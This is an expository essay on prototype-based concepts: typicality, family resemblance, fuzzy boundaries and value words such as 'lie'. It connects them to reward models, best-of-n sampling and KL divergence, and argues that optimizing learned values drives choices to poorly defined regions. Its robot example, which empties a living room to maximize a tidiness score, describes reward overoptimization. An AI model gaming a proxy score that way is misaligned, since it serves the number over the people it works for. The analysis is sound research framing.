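# Prototype-based concepts and the failure of learned values at category boundaries

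## Categories, learned values and optimization

A prototype-based concept rests on clear examples instead of a strict definition. Most people can recognize a clear case of a tidy room, an honest answer or a harmful act, but few could write a rule that covers every case. Psychologists have studied this pattern in how people think since the 1970s. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers teach AI systems what counts as good behaviour largely through examples and comparisons, and then have those systems search for whatever scores best. Some people who work on AI safety worry that the search will end in cases where the examples gave no clear guidance.

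### Categories and concepts

A category is a set of things that someone treats as equivalent. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly describes sorting as treating different things as the same. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a psychology textbook chapter, opens with an arbitrary category, the dust, pens, cup and orange on its author's desk. Trucks and trout are more useful categories because their members share many properties, so someone who learns that an unfamiliar object is a truck can infer a good deal about it. Likewise, a person who takes a new object for an apple can expect it to bruise when it falls.

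A concept is the representation, in a mind or a model, that determines what belongs to a category. A person's concept of a truck is in their head, so it can fail to match the trucks in the world.

Philosophers dispute what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: a concept is a mental representation, an ability (such as the ability to tell cats from other things), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be representations, and that view carries over to trained models, whose internal states researchers can inspect directly. Even on this view, the word has two uses. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the representation itself from the information a person draws on when using it, such as remembered examples, typical features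 and beliefs about causes. People draw on different parts of this information on different occasions.

### Likeness as distance

A mind or a machine needs some measure of similarity to generalize from known examples to a new case. Similarity is usually pictured as closeness in a feature space, where each item is a point and each measurable property is a dimension. For example, rooms could be compared on only two properties, the number of objects on the floor and the share of books on shelves. A room with two objects on the floor and 90% of its books shelved is close to a room with three and 85%, and far from one with forty and 10%.

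How close two points are depends on how much weight each dimension gets, which changes with context. Lupyan cites an experiment in which people judged gray to be more like white when judging hair and more like black when judging clouds. Learners often have to acquire the dimensions too. A child first sees the letter M as an arrangement of strokes and only later as a single shape.

Generalization, or applying what was learned from one case to another, then depends on distance. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, give the example of a bird that has been stung while eating a bumblebee. If the bird avoids only identical insects, it will get stung again. If it avoids everything that looks roughly similar, it misses the chance to eat harmless hoverflies. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the readiness to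 treat two things alike falls with the distance $d$ between them in such a space, steeply at first and then more slowly, often in proportion to $e^{-d}$.

A neural network trained on images contains a space of this kind, since it turns each image into a long list of numbers that gives a point in the space. Carstensen and colleagues took six sets of 120 photographs for which people had rated the similarity of pairs from 0 to 10, and measured the distances between the same pairs inside 24 vision models. Those distances accounted for about 87% of the variation in the distances implied by the human ratings, compared with 8% for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The model distances are therefore a good rough guide to what people find similar, although the 87% comes from averages over groups of pairs, which makes the fit look better. The models also tended to place very similar pictures, such as two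 giraffes, further apart than people would.

### Training a score from labels and comparisons

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an item to a category, usually with a score for how well each candidate category fits. Engineers train it on labeled items rather than writing a rule by hand. They measure how far the model's output is from the label, adjust the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeat this many times.

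Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, trained a model similar to a classifier that scores a table's tidiness between 0 and 1. They arranged objects neatly on simulated tables, following 413 hand-made patterns such as a fork to the left of a plate, and then scattered the objects one by one. They reversed each sequence to get five scenes from messy to tidy, which they labelled 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model learned from 224,225 such scenes to predict the label from the picture.

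It is hard, though, to say what makes a table 0.75 tidy, and much easier to say which of two tables is tidier. In *Tidy Up the Table*, Xu and Hsu (2023) describe tidiness as somewhat vague but easy for people to grasp, and they trained their score on pairs of pictures. They too started from tidy tables and disturbed them at random, and they treated the earlier picture in each sequence as the tidier one.

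A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the standard recipe for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with a final layer that returns a single number, gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between them into a probability that the person prefers the first:

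$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is about 0.05 if $P$ is 95% and about 3 if $P$ is 5%.

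The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and no point on the scale marks where answers start to be good. The data are also relative. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often just better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

Developers have also built judges that return more than one opaque number. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that write out their reasoning or a critique before they judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews methods in which a model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the grades, $r = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the grade on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Some of these systems start from a fixed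 set of principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Anyone can read the criteria, which is an advantage, but in many of these systems a trained model still determines what "harmless" covers in a given case.

All of these, even a tidiness score, are learned values, meaning trained representations of what is good or allowed that a system uses to score or choose options. Lambert points out that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment. A learned value is a model's stand-in for such a principle.

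### Using the score to choose

Xu and Hsu use their tidiness score to choose where to put objects, not just to grade photographs. Their system samples free spots for an object, generates an image of the table with the object in each spot, and picks the placement with the highest score. Kee and colleagues have their robot search through whole sequences of moves for the highest-scoring arrangement, and they report success in 88.5% of simulated trials and 85% of trials with a real robot arm.

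According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), developers typically use the reward model's score with language models in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers without being changed, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used to train the language model, so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

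The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a three-part system. Developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model, with a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version.

### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high-scoring options. In best-of-n sampling, the pressure rises with $n$. Suppose a language model produces a certain odd kind of answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores that kind above everything else. If the user gets the best of 2 answers, the odd one turns up about once in 500 questions. If the user gets the best of 10,000, it turns up practically every time, since the chance that 10,000 tries fail to produce it is less than 1 in 20,000.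 The language model and the reward model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the amount of selection.

Researchers usually put a number on this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would have produced unaided. For each answer, take the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before; the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's possible answers that a given answer outscores. Ordinary answers spread evenly over $u$ from 0 to 1, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. So

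$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this formula to measure the degree of optimization. The formula gives 0.19 for the best of 2 and 8.21 for the best of 10,000.

The derivation assumes a smooth spread of answers with no ties, and the formula can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely answers. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound. Comparisons across methods also need caution, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that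 reinforcement learning tends to produce a larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose a household robot learns to score tidiness from photographs of tidy and untidy rooms, and is then set to make the living room score as high as possible. The tidy rooms in the photographs had clear floors and straight cushions, but the robot can produce rooms unlike any in the photographs. It could throw away a half-finished jigsaw or carry all the furniture into the garden. Some people would call an empty living room tidy, and others would say the word no longer applies. The empty room still gets a score, and if that score is the highest the robot can reach, it will remove the furniture.

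A learned value that works well on ordinary cases may fail when a powerful search uses it to choose actions. The argument that it will fail has four premises.

1. Concepts learned from examples are graded: some items are clear members of the category, others are weaker or doubtful ones.
2. People, and the models that developers train on people's judgements, acquire value concepts such as harm, honesty and happiness in this way.
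3. These concepts are poorly defined away from the clear examples.
4. Optimization selects options from there, and does so more as the pressure rises.

If all four hold, a system that optimizes a learned value hard enough will end up choosing among options for which the value is not a reliable guide. It will then choose based on whatever numbers the trained model happens to return.

The third premise covers two situations that are easy to confuse. A boundary case is an item that competent judges disagree about, or that a single judge wavers on. A sparse region is a part of the feature space where the learner saw few or no examples. Living rooms with a jigsaw spread over the table are fairly common in photographs, and people may well disagree about whether such a room is tidy. A living room with the cushions glued to the sofa in perfect rows would be very rare in photographs, yet most people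 could easily judge it. Collecting more labels from more people would fill in the sparse region but would not make the judges agree about the jigsaw.

Most of the dispute over the fourth premise is about where the highest scores lie. Someone can accept that "tidy" has blurred edges and still doubt that a search for the tidiest room would lead to those edges, because the top-scoring room might be the clearest example of a tidy room. The opposite view is that the search will favour extreme solutions, which push some property to the limit of what is possible. The empty room, for example, has as much clear floor as possible.

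## Graded structure in human categories

The argument's first premise is that concepts learned from examples are graded. This contradicts the older, classical view that a concept is a definition, meaning a list of conditions that all members of the category meet and nothing else does. "Grandmother" fits this view, since it means a woman who is the parent of a parent. Smith and Medin (1981) found the view's assumptions both in work on language and in laboratory studies of how people learn concepts. If the classical view were right for ordinary words, all members would belong to their category equally, and any item would either meet the definition or fail it.

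### Typicality ratings and verification times

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested this in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit, furniture and weapons, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The instructions explained that a retriever is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, whichever breed the rater would prefer to own. When Rosch split the raters randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category. Raters agreed most about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the best example a 1.

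Averages over about a hundred people hide much individual variation. James Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006) describes a study in which people ranked nine members of a category by typicality and then ranked them again a week later. The median correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.77, so one person's ordering is much less stable than the group average.

Typicality also affects how quickly people categorize things. In a verification task, a person reads a sentence such as "a robin is a bird" and decides as fast as possible whether it is true. Rosch found in 1973 that typicality ratings predicted response times, with people answering faster for typical members. Typicality doesn't seem to be just a matter of how often people encounter something. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* notes that its author sees rugs and tables every day, but tables are still much more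 typical furniture.

Hampton separated the effect of typicality from the effect of how strongly people associate an item with its category, measured by how often they name it when listing members. He compared typical birds (nightingale, swift, dove) with atypical ones (ostrich, penguin, emu) that are equally well known and named equally often. He also compared often-named birds with rarely named ones of equal typicality. Making the false sentences harder to reject, with "a bat is a bird" instead of "a bus is a bird", increased the effect of typicality on response times but not the effect of naming frequency, so typicality is more than strength of association.

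### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what makes a member typical of its category. They started from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things a word covers need not all share any one feature. Those things may overlap the way relatives do, as when two sisters have the same nose and one of them walks like her uncle.

Four hundred students listed the attributes of everyday items, with a minute and a half for each item. There were 20 items in each of six categories. For each attribute $a$, Rosch and Mervis counted the number $n_a$ of items in the category that had it. The family resemblance score of an item $x$ is the sum of these counts over all its attributes:

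$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in x} n_a$$

An item scores high if many other members of its category share its attributes. Within each category, the ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons.

Four of the categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and two had none. The shared attribute for fruit was "you eat it", which is no use as a definition. Yet the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, compared with 2 for the five least typical. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a definition must exist because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

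It is hard to prove that a category has no definition, since the right conditions might be too abstract for students to list in 90 seconds. Hampton interviewed people at more length about eight categories, and for four of them, the features people mentioned were enough to separate members from non-members. The classical view may therefore be roughly right for some everyday words. Linguists have also proposed definitions of harder words, including "game", but Hampton easily finds counterexamples. One definition requires that people play for pleasure, which would exclude professional golf.

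Correlations in real categories also leave open whether shared attributes cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories of letter strings. One had six members:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter appears in all six. P appears in three strings, H in four, and so on, so the third string scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. The first string scores only 15. Students learned to tell categories like this one from others with no letters in common. They made 2.8 errors on average for the two central strings and 5.5 for the two outermost. Even after practice, they took 560 milliseconds to classify the central strings and 692 for the outermost. These differences disappeared in a control category where every string had the same score.

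A second experiment paired the same control category with a rival category that shared letters with some of its strings. Students now took 1,125 milliseconds on the strings that overlapped most with the rival and 909 on those that overlapped least, and they judged the overlapping strings less typical. The experiments were small, with 30 students in the first and 20 in the second, but they show that the pattern of shared features can produce typicality by itself.

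### Disagreement at the boundary

A category could have better and worse members and still have a sharp boundary, so evidence about boundaries has to come from other tasks. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like containers, some much wider for their depth than others, and asked what each one was. As the containers got wider, the answers changed gradually from "cup" to "bowl", and people disagreed about the ones in between. When he asked them to imagine the containers full of mashed potato, they switched to "bowl" at narrower widths, so the boundary also depended on what people thought the container was for.

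McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, asked whether each item belonged to its category, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about these items in the second session.

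Hampton puts the share of changed answers at up to 25% for such items. If people answered at random each time, half of the answers to an evenly split question would change. The lower figure suggests that people also differ from each other in lasting ways, which fits his remark that people generally disagree with each other more than with their own earlier answers.

Ignorance explains only part of this. When Hampton re-examined the disputed items, he found that a few involved unfamiliar things, such as whether a euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal, but others involved completely familiar things, such as whether a woman is an animal. In a later study he asked people why they had called an item "intermediate". The most common reason, at 31%, was that the answer depends on how broadly one takes the category. Not knowing enough about the item came second, at 25%.

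Letting people say they were unsure did not make their category judgments more consistent. Hampton and a student, Bayo Aina, gave one group the choices "yes" and "no" and another group "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no", and tested both again a week later. In the two-choice group, 83% of answers stayed the same, compared with 73% in the three-choice group. Some of that drop comes from having more answers to switch between. When the researchers counted only whether people had said "definitely yes", 84% stayed the same, no better than with two choices. More than 5% of the three-choice answers switched between "definitely yes" and "definitely no". People apparently cannot mark off a stable set of doubtful cases, because the boundary of that set is as unclear as the boundary of the category.

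### The prototype and exemplar models

Psychologists have two main models of how a learner gets from examples to graded judgements. In the prototype model, the learner averages the members of a category into one summary point and compares each new item with that point. In the exemplar model, the learner remembers individual members and compares each new item with all of them.

Both models usually measure similarity with Shepard's falling curve, written here for two items $x$ and $y$:

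$$s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}, \qquad d(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - y_k|$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, $d$ is the distance, $x_k$ is the position of $x$ on dimension $k$, $w_k$ is the weight that the learner gives that dimension, and $c$ sets how steeply similarity falls. In the prototype model, the probability of placing $x$ in category $A$ and not $B$ depends on its similarity to the two prototypes, $p_A$ and $p_B$:

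$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{s(x,p_A)}{s(x,p_A) + s(x,p_B)}$$

The exemplar model, in the form that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed, adds up similarities to the individual members:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)}$$

The chance of choosing a category equals its share of the total similarity. This applies a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

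The two models often agree, but not always. Suppose a child knows three dogs, weighing 3, 8 and 10 kg, and three cats, weighing 4, 5 and 6 kg, and has nothing but weight to go on. The average dog weighs 7 kg and the average cat 5 kg. The child now meets an animal of 2 kg. With $c$ and the weight on the single dimension both set to 1, the results are:

| Model | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | Probability of "dog" |
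|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $e^{-5} = 0.007$ | $e^{-3} = 0.050$ | 12% |
| Exemplar | $e^{-1} + e^{-6} + e^{-8} = 0.371$ | $e^{-2} + e^{-3} + e^{-4} = 0.203$ | 65% |

The animal is more similar to the average cat than to the average dog, so the prototype model favours "cat". But the most similar animal the child has met is the 3 kg dog, and that one memory is enough to make the exemplar model favour "dog".

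An animal of 1,000 kg is far from anything the child has seen, and its similarity to every dog and cat is practically zero. Yet the probability of "dog" is 88% in the prototype model and 98% in the exemplar model, because both formulas compare the categories only with each other, and one tiny similarity can still be many times larger than another. Hampton (1998), *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, uses a different prototype model, in which an item belongs to a category only if its similarity to the prototype passes a threshold, $s(x,p) > t$. With any reasonable threshold, the 1,000 kg animal is neither a dog nor a cat.

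How far learning spreads also depends on how typical the examples are. Hampton describes a study of four patients with aphasia, a language disorder, who practised naming either eight typical or eight atypical members of a category. Only practice on the atypical items improved their naming of the rest of the category. He attributes this to atypical items being scattered widely in feature space, while typical ones sit together near the middle. Four patients are very few, but the result suggests that a learner who sees only clear cases may learn less about the category as a whole.

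### Typicality, membership and vagueness

Typicality is how good an example of its category an item is. Degree of membership is how far the item belongs to the category. Vagueness is a property of the concept. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague if its category has no clearly defined boundary. The three are easy to mix up, and Rosch's rating scale mixed typicality with membership, since a rating of 7 could mean either that an item was a poor example or that it was not a member.

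| Item and category | Typicality | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Robin as a bird | High | Certain |
| Penguin as a bird | Low | Certain |
| Bookends as furniture | Middling | Disputed |
| Whale as a fish | Fairly high | Most people say no |
| 798 as an even number | Lower than 400 | Certain |

A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but nobody who knows about penguins doubts that it is one. The threshold version of the prototype model can explain this. Suppose the threshold for "bird" is 0.2, and a robin has a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype and a penguin 0.5, so both are well above the threshold. Small day-to-day changes in memory or attention would alter how typical the penguin seems, but people would still classify it as a bird. The same changes would move an item at 0.21 above the threshold on some days and below it on others, just as people change their answers about whether bookends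 are furniture.

Hampton reports in *Concepts in human adults* that for most categories, the share of people who include an item in the category rises regularly with its typicality. Some animals break this pattern because they look like one kind and belong to another. For example, people rate a whale as quite typical of fish but rarely classify it as one. A single measure of similarity cannot explain both judgments, so people must either weigh appearance differently in the two tasks or use other knowledge when they classify.

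In a well-known challenge to Rosch's method, *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated her rating and verification experiments with categories that have exact definitions, including odd number, even number and female. People still rated some members as better examples than others, and they verified the better examples faster. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that being an odd number was not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

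Graded ratings are therefore not enough to show graded membership. Hampton accepts this and suggests that people who have to rank items will use any difference they can find, such as how familiar or simple a number is. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that closeness to an ideal can also raise typicality. The disagreement and wavering that McCloskey and Glucksberg found are better evidence for unclear boundaries, because their participants were judging membership rather than typicality.

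Even that evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries, which speakers know only in part. On this view, bookends either are or are not furniture, and people who disagree about it are like people who disagree about the length of a river. Hampton points out that this is compatible with prototypes, since people could have a blurred representation of a sharp category. Either way, people's judgements do not show a sharp boundary.

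### Objections to prototype theory

A prototype is an average, and an average leaves out how much the members vary. In 1989 experiments that Hampton discusses, Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Over a set of similar pairs, 63% put the object in the category whose members vary more, here pizzas. Yet 69% of another group judged it more similar to the category with a fixed size. The two groups' answers should match if similarity decides membership.

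Hampton replies that categories can have different thresholds. Something has to be very similar to the standard quarter to count as a quarter, while pizzas can vary more, and people can learn from examples how much variation to allow. He also notes that other researchers found the mismatch only when people were thinking aloud. His reply seems right to me, but it means the learner has to store some information about how much a category's members vary, as well as the prototype. An exemplar model already has this information because it stores the members themselves.

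Combined concepts raise a different problem, which Hampton (2017) sets out in *Compositionality and Concepts*. The best-known advocate of this objection is the philosopher Jerry Fodor. People understand new phrases from the meanings of the parts, so concepts must combine in a regular way, but prototypes often do not. For example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Fodor concluded that people may have prototypes for their concepts, but that the concepts themselves must be something else.

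Hampton answers that people do not combine everyday concepts very logically. In his studies, people said that chess is a sport which is a game, but also that it is not a sport. They said that a mushroom is not a fruit and not a vegetable, but that it is one or the other. Most of them also thought "all ravens are black" more likely to be true than "all jungle ravens are black", although the first statement guarantees the second. People would make such mistakes if they were blending prototypes. This reply does not explain how the same people can reason logically when they try, which Hampton treats as a central problem for the field.

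Other critics argue that people classify things by explaining them. People may use background theories about what makes something a bird, much as a doctor looks for the disease that accounts for a patient's symptoms. Rips told participants about a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after contact with hazardous chemicals. Participants judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird.

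Hampton and two colleagues repeated the experiment. When students judged both typicality and membership, as in the original, 17 said the creature was still the same kind and 12 said it had changed. When other students judged only membership, the numbers were 8 and 19. Asking both questions may have encouraged people to answer them differently. In another of Hampton's studies, only a third of people accepted that the offspring of two zebras was still a zebra after a special diet had made it look and behave like a horse.

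Hampton replies more broadly that a prototype can include hidden features and the causal links between features. A car that has a motor and needs fuel would still be very odd if the motor only drove the windscreen wipers. This richer prototype can account for many of the examples, but it makes prototype theory harder to distinguish from the theory-based view it is supposed to compete with.

### What the mind stores

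Rosch warned in 1978 against confusing prototype effects with stored prototypes, and according to Hampton she doubted that people store prototypes at all. Later work gives her doubt some support. In a study Hampton cites, people sorted unfamiliar plant foods into fruits and vegetables. Similarity to individual fruits and vegetables they already knew predicted their choices better than similarity to an average fruit or vegetable. Another study found that exemplar models, which rely on similarity to known examples, usually predict typicality ratings better than prototype models too.

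Exemplar models also have gaps. Researchers have developed them mostly on small artificial categories, and Hampton notes that they do little to explain general statements such as "birds fly", which people accept despite knowing about penguins. Prototype and exemplar storage may not be mutually exclusive. Hampton describes a simple neural network by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland that learns facts such as "a canary is yellow" by gradually adjusting its connections. The network shows both prototype and exemplar effects, although it has no built-in list of averages or remembered members.

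People reliably treat some members of everyday categories as better examples than others, and they disagree and waver about items near the edge. There is much less doubt about this graded behaviour than about the theories meant to explain it. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in a précis of his book *Doing without Concepts*, says the study of concepts is in an odd state of disarray. The first premise depends only on the behaviour, so it can be true whether people store prototypes, exemplars or something else.

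## Whether value words are graded categories

Most of the evidence for graded structure comes from concrete things such as birds, fruit and furniture. The second premise concerns words such as "harm", "honest" and "happy", which psychologists have studied much less. Among value words, "lie" probably has the longest experimental record.

### Eight stories about lying

In *Prototype Semantics*, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) proposed that a typical lie has three components: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive the listener. They wrote a short story for each of the eight combinations of present and absent components. Their 67 readers, all native speakers of American English, said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Together the two answers gave a score from 1 (surely not a lie) to 7 (surely a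 lie), with 4 for "can't say".

In *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, Adha (2020) later gave Indonesian speakers lightly adapted versions of the same stories. The table lists these versions with their average scores from 102 readers.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Indonesian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who has eaten a cake denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
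| A guest politely praises a dismal party and doesn't expect his hostess to believe him | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| A boy hides a trip to play video games by saying he will pass the cookie store, unaware that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl avoiding a math test says she is sick, and to her surprise she is | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
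| A woman asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend says, correctly, that he has been ill, but she met him last night | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| A man with football tickets calls in sick, and really is | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully denies moving a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

Coleman and Kay predicted that adding a component to a story would always make it more of a lie. Three components give eight possible stories and 19 pairs in which one story has all the components of the other and at least one more. In all 19 pairs, most of the American readers gave the fuller story the higher score, and 18 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

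The Americans gave the most weight to the speaker's belief, less to the intention to deceive, and the least to whether the statement was false. They therefore ranked the girl who turned out to be sick above the polite guest, and the guest above the boy with the video games. The nurse's honest mistake came last of the six mixed stories.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. This definition keeps the two components that the Americans weighted most and drops the third. A defender of the classical view could cite it to show that "lie" has a definition, but it can't explain why readers thought the guest was closer to lying, because neither the guest nor the boy meets it.

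A story could average 4 because everyone hesitated, or because half the readers were sure it was a lie and half were sure it wasn't. Either would make the story a boundary case, but neither would show that lying itself comes in degrees. Coleman and Kay left out the 4 of 71 readers who misjudged the two extreme stories. This helped put those stories at the ends of the scale, but with so few readers excluded, it can't have made much difference.

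### Different languages, different weights

The Indonesian readers used the components very differently. Averaged over the four pairs of stories that differ in only one component, falsity adds 3.1 points to their scores, the intention to deceive adds 1.4, and the speaker's belief adds 0.7. They gave the nurse 4.59, while American, Arabic and Hungarian readers had given her between 1.94 and 2.97. Adha concludes that belief may play no part in the Indonesian concept. This conclusion looks slightly too strong, because the Indonesian averages follow Coleman and Kay's prediction in all 19 pairs, although in one by only 0.05. Each combination of components had only one story, so other details of the stories also affect the scores. One reader called the nurse's statement a lie partly because its consequences were serious.

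Other replications, reviewed in Adha's dissertation, also differ on the order. Arabic speakers in Mecca gave the same order as the Americans, while Japanese speakers put falsity first and intention last. Hardin's *The Spanish notion of Lie* (2010) found that the prototype also fits Ecuadorian Spanish, but with a different order and a larger role for cultural considerations, especially in social lies. Eve Sweetser's *The definition of lie* similarly traces the meaning of the English word to cultural models of how people exchange information.

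Translation may explain some of this. The Japanese word *uso* can describe an untrue statement without accusing the speaker of anything, so Japanese and American readers may have been applying two different concepts. But English speakers also disagree among themselves. Adha describes an experiment by Turri and Turri in which Jacob wants to mislead federal agents about where his friend is. He tells them she is at the grocery store, and by chance she is. 10% of participants said he had lied, and the rest said he only thought he had. Wiegmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with differently worded answer choices, and 81% said he had lied. The figure was 58% among people whom the researchers had alerted that the statement was true.

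The three components nearly always occur together in everyday lies, so people have to decide which one matters only when an unusual case separates them. The writer Scott Alexander has made a similar argument about happiness, whose different meanings coincide in ordinary lives but not in extreme ones.

### Averages and ideals

The prototype model of the previous section compares an item with the average member of its category, which is the wrong comparison for some categories. Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people form to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. Participants rated how similar each item was to other members of its category (its closeness to the average), how often it turned up as a member, and how well it served the category's goal (its closeness to the ideal). Closeness to the ideal helped predict which items people called good examples, and for goal-based categories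 it was a better predictor than closeness to the average.

The ideal diet food has no calories, although hardly any real food is like that. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* explains that typical features matter because many members share them, while ideals matter because they serve the category's goal, even if no member reaches them. Ideals also affect more ordinary categories. In a 2000 study, tree experts judged how good an example a tree was by how close it came to an ideal rather than to the average tree.

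This changes which item scores highest. Suppose the foods that a dieter eats have 50, 80 and 110 calories per serving. If a good diet food is one that resembles the average, a food with $x$ calories might score

$$e^{-|x-80|/30},$$

which is highest at 80 and falls in both directions. If a good diet food is one that comes close to the ideal, the score might instead be

$$e^{-x/30},$$

which keeps rising until $x$ reaches 0, below every food on the list. Someone who picks the highest-scoring option gets an ordinary diet food from the first formula and a glass of water from the second.

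A value concept centered on an ideal therefore gives its highest score to something outside the ordinary members, even without a hard search. A reward model can learn the same pattern from pairwise comparisons. If people prefer 50 calories to 80 and 80 to 110, the model learns that fewer is better, and no pair shows where fewer stops being better.

An ideal case can still be a clear one. An answer with nothing false or misleading in it is about as clear an example of honesty as there is. The diet example goes wrong because "no calories" is the ideal for only one property of a diet food, and people also expect food to nourish them.

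### What counts as normal

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) found that people mix the average and the ideal without noticing when they judge what is normal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television per day. A third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a normal amount.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
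| Hours of TV per day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Percent of students who cheat on an exam | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Tax cheating was one of the exceptions. The researchers chose topics where they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so we can't infer from the 70% how often this happens in general.

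A second experiment tested typicality more directly. Bear and Knobe wrote six short descriptions for each of eight categories, including dogs, hospitals, salads and grandmothers. One group of people rated how average each description was, another how ideal, and a third how prototypical. Ratings of averageness alone explained 50% of the variation in prototypicality, and adding ratings of idealness raised this to 87%. For example, the grandmother rated most average sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be left alone, but people rated a sweeter one, who told stories and knitted in front of her grandchildren, as more prototypical.

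These are correlations, but Bear and Knobe also manipulated the ideal directly. They showed people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each, along with a grade from A to F for how well it hunted. The best length was different for each person. When people then adjusted a picture to look like a normal stagnar, their choices shifted towards both the average length and the best length. People who had to make an *average* stagnar did not shift towards the best length, so the first group had not just misremembered what they saw. The effect was modest, with the two lengths together explaining 15% of the variation in the lengths people chose as normal.

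A developer who asks people how much lying is normal in a conversation would thus get answers that partly reflect how much lying those people think there should be. A reader couldn't tell how much of each answer was observation and how much was approval.

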